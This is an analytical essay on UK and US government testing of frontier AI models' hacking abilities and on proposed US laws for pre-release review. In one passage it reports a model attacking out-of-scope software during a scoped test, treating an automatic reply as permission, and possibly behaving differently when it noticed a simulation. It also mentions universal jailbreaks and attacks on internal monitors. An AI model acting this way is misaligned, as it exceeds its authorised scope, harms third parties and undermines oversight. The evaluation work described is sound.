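The institute's best-known test, The Last Ones, is the 32-step simulated attack that it later gave to open-weight models. A model starts with access to the undefended network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

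GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it did so in two of ten attempts, while UK AISI's later article reports three. With only ten attempts, a difference of one means very little. On separate short expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, so the two models were about level, although rival companies made them and describe them differently.

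By then both models could do nearly all of the longest of the institute's short tasks, so it was running out of hard ones. It spent five months building a tougher network, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no route deliberately left open. The staff predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra got through on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

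| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The last two counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. A typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

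Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. The network had automatic protection but no security team, no real users and no old, forgotten machines. One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work in the simulation, and a router error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

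Five months is a long time to spend building a test in this field. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that is right, the models tested on Zero Energy were about twice as capable by this measure as those on sale when its builders started. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the trend.

### Had the developers already found it?

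Developers have mostly known about dangerous hacking abilities before government tests confirmed them. Anthropic knew that Mythos was dangerous before UK AISI's results came out, and OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra. Since a test is worth running only for what the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored, critics can call these results expensive confirmation of what developers already knew.

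The September test of GPT-6 Astra is a better example for the supporters. UK AISI examined the model before its public release, with the hacking classifiers switched off, and gave it a simulated security test with a limited scope. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack on software outside that scope, inserting malicious code into projects that other people relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

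Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A critic could say that "use your best judgement" is close to permission, but a busy manager might give the same vague answer, so the test is fairly realistic in that respect. The institute was more worried that Astra may have acted differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

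OpenAI's safety document for the same model reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful, unauthorised actions when browsing or doing office work. UK AISI found the reverse in hacking. Both findings can be right, because the settings differ, but someone who had read only OpenAI's document would have expected the new model to be the better behaved of the two. The public therefore learned something important from an outsider's test that was missing from the developer's headline findings. OpenAI may still have known about the problem, since a company may know more about its model than it publishes.

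Testers also find flaws that the company can repair. UK AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models since at least 2025, and it has attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own agents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold improvement. The companies would probably have made some of that improvement without the institute. Britain's AI minister said that the institute finds weaknesses and fixes them with developers before the models are widely used, but the institute could still get past the safeguards of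 every system it had tested.

In the United States, CAISI's researchers examined both Anthropic's original safeguards and the replacements it built after Amazon's discovery. Developers can easily accept this kind of testing because it improves the product and nobody has to decide whether to block anything.

### Showing danger and showing safety

Suppose a model completes an attack in one of every ten attempts on average. A tester who makes ten attempts will see no success about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A criminal who makes 30 attempts will succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time. At $168 a run, those 30 attempts would cost about $5,000.

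A government can afford $5,000 too, so for hacking it can largely solve this problem by running the test more often. It will have more trouble accounting for attacks its staff never thought of, or for better tools that someone later builds for the model. UK AISI therefore treats its scores as a minimum. It expected the Astra models to be more capable than its results showed, because they had behaved in ways it had not seen in earlier tests.

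If a score shows only the minimum a model can do, a high score is evidence of danger, but a low score is weak evidence of safety. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 attempts, which proves that it can break into that network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it couldn't do so with a bigger budget or a person helping it. Even Astra's result holds only for the conditions of the test, and a real company with a good security team might have stopped the attack.

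Passing a test is still some evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier example, 1 model in 100 is dangerous and a test catches half of the dangerous ones, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 200 chance of being dangerous. The test has halved the risk, but that benefit is lost if hospitals and banks respond by trusting the model with twice as much. The critics are right that a certificate could have this effect. They are wrong if they mean that testing is therefore useless, because test results can be published without a certificate. UK AISI's reports on Mythos and Astra described specific attacks and stated the limits of the evidence, without certifying anything.

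### What a government can add

The clearest gain from government testing is that it allows models from different companies to be compared. Each developer tests its own models with its own methods, which it can change at any time. UK AISI has run the same hacking tests on every company's models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, so in April it could compare Mythos with its predecessors and rivals. Buyers and officials had no other like-for-like check on Anthropic's claims.

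Independence from the companies also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluation firms, but they can limit what those firms see or stop using them. A government body doesn't rely on the companies for income, but it still needs them to grant access as long as testing is voluntary. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its study of cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

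Governments also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no company can. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy. Outsiders cannot judge how much secret intelligence has improved the results, because findings that depend on it are usually secret too.

The public gains most from the warnings. After the December results, Haigh told British organisations to fix security holes within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This advice helps people who will never use an OpenAI model, and it works even if nobody blocks a release. But the advice came late. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had been on public sale for two weeks when UK AISI published, although the institute had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter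 safeguards against hacking.

### CAISSI's money, leaders and silence

The American testing centre could not easily do the same work. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the present $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year.

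Running a test is cheap, as the $168 attacks show. The main expense is hiring people who can design one, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that such people can easily earn more in private companies.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher within days of his arrival, which some officials linked to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, was still acting director in November.

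In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that its staff went on testing models internally. The centre still published findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Withholding the assessments weakens the case for testing more than the small budget does, because a warning kept inside the government cannot help a hospital prepare, and outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

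In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Some people thought this would bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that the administration would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, one could equally fear that the administration would make them harsher on a company it disliked.

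UK AISI is also part of a government, and it gave the prime minister its December findings before he made a statement about human control of AI. But it published them, with their caveats, the next day. It also published a long account of its own worst mistake, which an office under orders to stay quiet would probably not have done.

Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency makes the most important American judgements, helping to set the classified threshold and deciding which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, should check the standards. Officials would still make the final decision. That would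 protect the threshold from technical mistakes, but the centres would be working for the same Defense Department that tried to cut off Anthropic, and the public still could not check the result.

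## Can a testing law be written that meets the objections?

Trump's order gives the National Security Agency no power to keep a model off the market. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would give the agency that power and a deadline for using it. The other main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on private assessors and lets a company release a model without waiting for them. Other proposals would test models without blocking their release.

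### A deadline that ends in release

Gottheimer's bill leaves much of the detail to the Commerce Department, which would write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to submit a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The developer could release the model if the agency hasn't finished its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

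This default addresses much of the complaint about delay. Under a licensing system, an overworked agency can keep a product off the market by doing nothing, as the FDA's late decisions on generic drugs showed. Under Gottheimer's bill, if the NSA were too short-staffed to respond in time, it would lose its chance to object, and the developer would be delayed by two months at most.

But the deadline only matters if the agency doesn't respond. An official who hasn't finished a review by day 59 can allow the release and take the blame if the model does harm, or he can send a recommendation. If the FDA's critics are right about officials, he will send one. The developer then generally has to carry it out before release, and MeriTalk mentions neither a limit on what the agency may recommend nor an appeal. A recommendation to test for six more months would meet the deadline but defeat its purpose.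 Officials could also claim that the 30 days had never started because the developer's file was incomplete.

Repeat reviews are another cost. At the earlier figure of $100 million for a month's delay, a laboratory that substantially modified its main model every two months and waited 30 days each time would lose about $600 million a year. It would probably save up its changes and release them together. Some of those changes would be safety fixes, which the Commerce Department would be wise to exempt.

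Libertarians have particular reason to object to the choice of the NSA. Londoño expects any office with power over releases to use it for political punishment, and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which a court found had punished Anthropic for its views. But the laboratories don't pay the NSA, and it already has intelligence that private testers lack. Congress could remove much of the danger by requiring each recommendation to cite a test result and letting the developer challenge it before a judge within days. The *Freedman* line of cases would probably require that prompt review anyway if a model is speech.

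### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, bases a developer's duties on its size. The revenue and spending figures in the table cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
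| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The top tier resembles a scheme that Hadfield and Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would make companies buy regulatory services from private regulators that they license. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures struggle to turn legal duties into technical ones, and that leaving the standards to industry takes decisions away from elected officials. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

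The tiers address most of the complaint about small firms. A company that spends $50 million on a model would have to file at most a report on it. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't extend the audits to startups on their own. But a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be covered, however dangerous it is, until Congress changes the law.

The bill also deals with the shortage of assessors better than its critics acknowledge. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire one after the department first licenses an assessor with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there are, how much work they can take and what keeps others out. One assessor with room isn't enough for several laboratories, so a queue could still form. That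 would delay the assessors' reports, but no model's release depends on them.

It is less certain that the assessors would be any good. Each developer chooses and pays its own assessor, which rewards leniency. To counter this, the bill requires assessors to prove their independence from the industry and to send each report to the government and the client at the same time. An assessor also loses its licence if a model it passed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But dangerous models are rare, so a lenient assessor might work for years before one exposed it. The bill also protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so victims could rarely hold them to account. A libertarian who trusts courts more than regulators has good reason to object to that protection.

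The bill does better on access. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that testers currently see only what a company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The bill would require a very large developer to open its unredacted records, staff and systems to its assessor, whose report would have to describe anything it couldn't examine. That would reduce false assurance, but the article also notes that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and better access wouldn't create one.

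The standard that assessors apply is harder to defend. They have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Critics of the FDA have long wanted regulators to count benefits, but Hayek's objection still applies, because neither an agency nor a firm of security specialists knows what a model is worth to its users.

The bill contains a kind of marginal-risk test. It disregards harm from information that the public can already find in much the same form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's published weights. This stops risk from climbing gradually through releases that each look harmless compared with the last. Developers also couldn't cite Chinese open models, which are the main reason to think that stopping an American one achieves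 little. Another clause covers weapons assistance that is "not publicly available" but lacks the exception for AI models, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers help that another model already provides.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's real power over releases is the Commerce Secretary's emergency order, which requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

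Most of the procedure consists of protections that Anthropic lacked when it received the Fable letter. The Secretary must state the basis for the order and what the company has to do to get it lifted. He must give the company a chance to fix the problem first or, if there is no time, explain why in writing. At a hearing, he must hand over the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 unless he makes a new finding.

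For libertarians, the most valuable clause makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground is unenforceable, and the company can sue. The clause would do much to prevent another Fable, but it depends on the reason officials give. If they called a jailbreak serious but not catastrophic, or treated it as a problem of foreign access to technology, they could argue that export law was still available. The clause also wouldn't have covered the Pentagon's action in February, which the government defended by saying it no longer trusted Anthropic.

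The bill is weaker on judicial review. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or his authority is unconstitutional. If a company asked for a hearing at once, the Secretary could take 30 days to decide, and the order could run for another seven. He could keep a model off the market for 37 days, or 45 if the company took its full ten days to apply, and then let the order lapse without a judge seeing his evidence. The Fable shutdown lasted 18 days. If a court treated models as speech, this limit on review would probably be the bill's most vulnerable feature.

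An order can also apply to a single channel of access, so the Secretary could forbid a company from publishing a model's weights while letting it sell access to the model. Once the weights are published, an order achieves little, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, not strangers who have copies. Officials who understand this will want to act before publication, when they have less evidence.

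### One model under each bill

Suppose a very large laboratory finishes a closed model on 1 March 2028 without noticing a flaw that lets criminals use it to break into power companies. The table shows what would happen to the model under each bill, assuming that the NSA or the assessor finds the flaw.

| 2028 | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Laboratory submits the model to the NSA | Laboratory publishes its report and releases the model |
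| 10 March | | Assessor finds the flaw |
| 13 March | | Last day for the assessor to tell the Commerce Secretary |
| 14 March | | Secretary suspends the model |
| 20 March | | Laboratory fixes the flaw and applies to have the order lifted |
| 31 March | NSA extends its review | |
| 3 April | | Last day for the Secretary's answer; sales resume |
| 25 April | NSA recommends a new filter | |
| 16 May | Laboratory finishes the filter and releases the model | |

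Under Gottheimer's bill, the laboratory loses 76 days of sales, worth about $250 million at $100 million a month. Under the FRONTIER Act it loses 20 days, or about $67 million, but criminals have the flawed model for 13 days. If they do $100 million of damage a month, as in the earlier example, that adds about $43 million, which still leaves the FRONTIER Act much cheaper. Gottheimer's bill does better only if the damage exceeds roughly $430 million a month. If the model had no flaw, the laboratory would lose no sales under the FRONTIER Act and a month's worth under Gottheimer's bill.

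The result reverses if the weights are published. No order could recall the copies that criminals downloaded in the first two weeks, and at the same rate those criminals would do $2.4 billion of damage over two years. A law that combined the two bills could require review of open models before publication and rely on emergency orders for closed ones, which is nearly the opposite of the White House's August framework.

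### A FINRA for AI

In summer 2026 the administration was considering another arrangement. Lawfare cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new regulator would also report to the SEC.

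A private body could pay better salaries than an agency and revise its tests without waiting months for a federal rule. It would also be easy for the companies it oversees to capture. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which supports the idea, notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might begin with a handful. The article therefore recommends barring members from deciding which companies the rules cover.

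*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), written for the Cato Institute, raises constitutional doubts about applying the FINRA model to AI. Congress may let private experts help a regulator, but it generally can't give them coercive power without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case, since expulsion could put the firm out of business. A body that could revoke a model's certificate would have similar power over an AI lab.

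Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, adds an objection based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. People who exercise real executive power must take office through a process that involves Congress, and nobody at FINRA has. According to *FINRA Under Fire*, an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, recent rulings suggest that some federal judges share such concerns but have not acted on them.

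Officials could satisfy the courts by supervising the private body closely, but they would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was meant to avoid. Frazier thinks this happened in securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to take the lead, with the government holding its power in reserve. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules.

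Frazier would therefore divide the testing among several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of danger and answering to the agency that already deals with it, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for the tests. Either a federal agency would still decide whether to suspend a model, or a suspension would take effect only after prompt independent review, with fixed deadlines and a designated court. Frazier admits that companies might shop around for the most lenient tester. Testers might also disagree about a general-purpose model.

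The FRONTIER Act does fairly well by his standard, because its assessors only report and refer, while a Senate-confirmed Secretary issues the orders.

### Testing without a veto

A simpler law would make developers give the government centre a model some weeks before release and let the centre publish what it finds, but give it no power to block the release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is close to this. Without a veto, most of the free-speech objection disappears, and there could be almost no delay if the centre ran its tests alongside the developer's own. The centre would need more money. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have established it in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop, though its standards would have been voluntary.

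The main libertarian worry about this design is that officials who couldn't block a model under the testing law could use a bad result as a strong pretext for another letter under the export rules. A company about to sell shares might withdraw its model before receiving a letter. A testing law without a veto therefore needs something like the FRONTIER Act's clause on exclusive procedures even more than a law with a veto does.

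Others would reward good results. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, wants CAISI to identify the industry's best safety practice for each kind of risk and the models that meet it. Developers of those models would be protected from state-law liability for that risk, and CAISI would raise the standard as the best models improved. Dean Ball has favoured letting developers opt into certification by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from suits over customers' misuse. Under a similar California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and certification would have given developers a defence in injury suits.

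These schemes are voluntary and block nothing, so they meet many libertarian objections. But protection from lawsuits is a weak incentive to prevent a catastrophe. The $50 billion firm in the earlier example had an expected liability of only $50 million, so it wouldn't spend $200 million on a precaution to gain protection from those suits. The incentive is strongest for ordinary harms, where lawsuits already work reasonably well.

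Liccardo's version has two further problems. He doubts that anyone can test models reliably, yet under his plan a test result would cancel the rights of people the model later harmed, which makes false assurance more harmful. He also wants safer developers to gain a "decisive regulatory advantage" over their rivals. If the leading laboratories define best practice, a smaller competitor could lose its protection whenever those laboratories improved. An open-weight developer might never qualify for protection if best practice included monitoring users.

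### State laws

Any federal law has to settle what happens to the states' own rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the sponsor's summary lists the laws the bill would displace: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety bill that legislators passed shortly before the June federal draft.

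The commentary warns that nothing ties this ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules as compelled speech, the ban on state laws could survive, and one added sentence would prevent that. The ban also covers every AI developer, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If someone trained a dangerous model with less computation, federal law wouldn't require an audit and states would be barred from requiring one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws.

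The industry's main reason to support the law is the ban on state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The Cato Institute also prefers a framework from Congress to a patchwork of state laws or executive orders.

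Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the federal rules into a minimum that states could exceed. That would close the gap for cheap models, but it would also remove the main reason for a libertarian to accept the bill, since companies would face federal audits on top of fifty sets of state rules.

### Cato and the new Congress

No testing bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Gottheimer's bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. The revised text of the FRONTIER Act had not appeared by 29 November. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will die, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

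Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, hoped to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before then. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems after release. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model might therefore not qualify until it had been on sale for a year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured tests, which would probably rule out the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. Lieu was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Stan reports that the Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state laws.

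Democrats will control both houses from January, but to override a veto they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for a light-touch law, because any bill would probably need the signature of a president who prefers light regulation. In May Londoño explained that a light touch still means acting, but without rigid rules that could smother the technology before anyone understands its benefits. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would have the government act where clear market failures hold back AI research or adoption, or where uncertainty about the rules prevents important development.

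Frazier's criteria would allow more regulation than they seem to. When a developer skips a worthwhile precaution because it could never pay for the resulting disaster, that is a standard market failure, and a catastrophe would certainly hold back adoption. The Fable letter created uncertainty about the rules, so his second criterion supports a law that replaces such letters with a fixed procedure. A narrow statute could closely resemble the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, with faster access to a judge.

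Londoño's reliance on the veto also has a drawback for libertarians, because the president who could veto a heavy testing law could also veto a law limiting his own use of export controls.

The table shows how well each design meets the objections. It does not measure how many dangers each design would catch, so a law that required no testing would score best. The Cato row assumes a narrow statute that gives no agency general power over releases.

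| Design | Speech | Capture | Arbitrary power | Open release | Delay | False assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Partly met: deadline, but no reported appeal | Mostly met: laboratories don't pay the testers | Not met: no reported limit on recommendations | Not met: depends on the NSA | Partly met: 60 days, repeated for updates | Not met |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly met: no approval needed, but up to 45 days without a judge | Partly met: small firms exempt, but laboratories pay assessors | Mostly met: written reasons and one procedure | Mostly met: publication allowed unless an order forbids it | Met outside emergencies | Partly met: reports must admit gaps |
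| FINRA for AI | Not met if it can block releases | Not met: few members | Partly met: SEC supervision | Unclear | Unclear | Not met |
| Frazier's specialist testers | Partly met: deadlines and a court | Partly met: competing testers | Mostly met: only public bodies coerce | Not addressed | Partly met | Partly met: public comparison of testers |
| Compulsory test, no veto | Mostly met | Mostly met | Not met: export rules remain | Met | Mostly met if tests overlap | Mostly met: findings without a certificate |
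| Liccardo's referee | Met | Not met: leaders set the standard | Not met: export rules remain | Partly met: legal protection may be out of reach | Met | Not met: results cancel liability |
| Cato's narrow statute | Met | Met | Met only if it limits export rules | Met | Met | Met: no official verdict |
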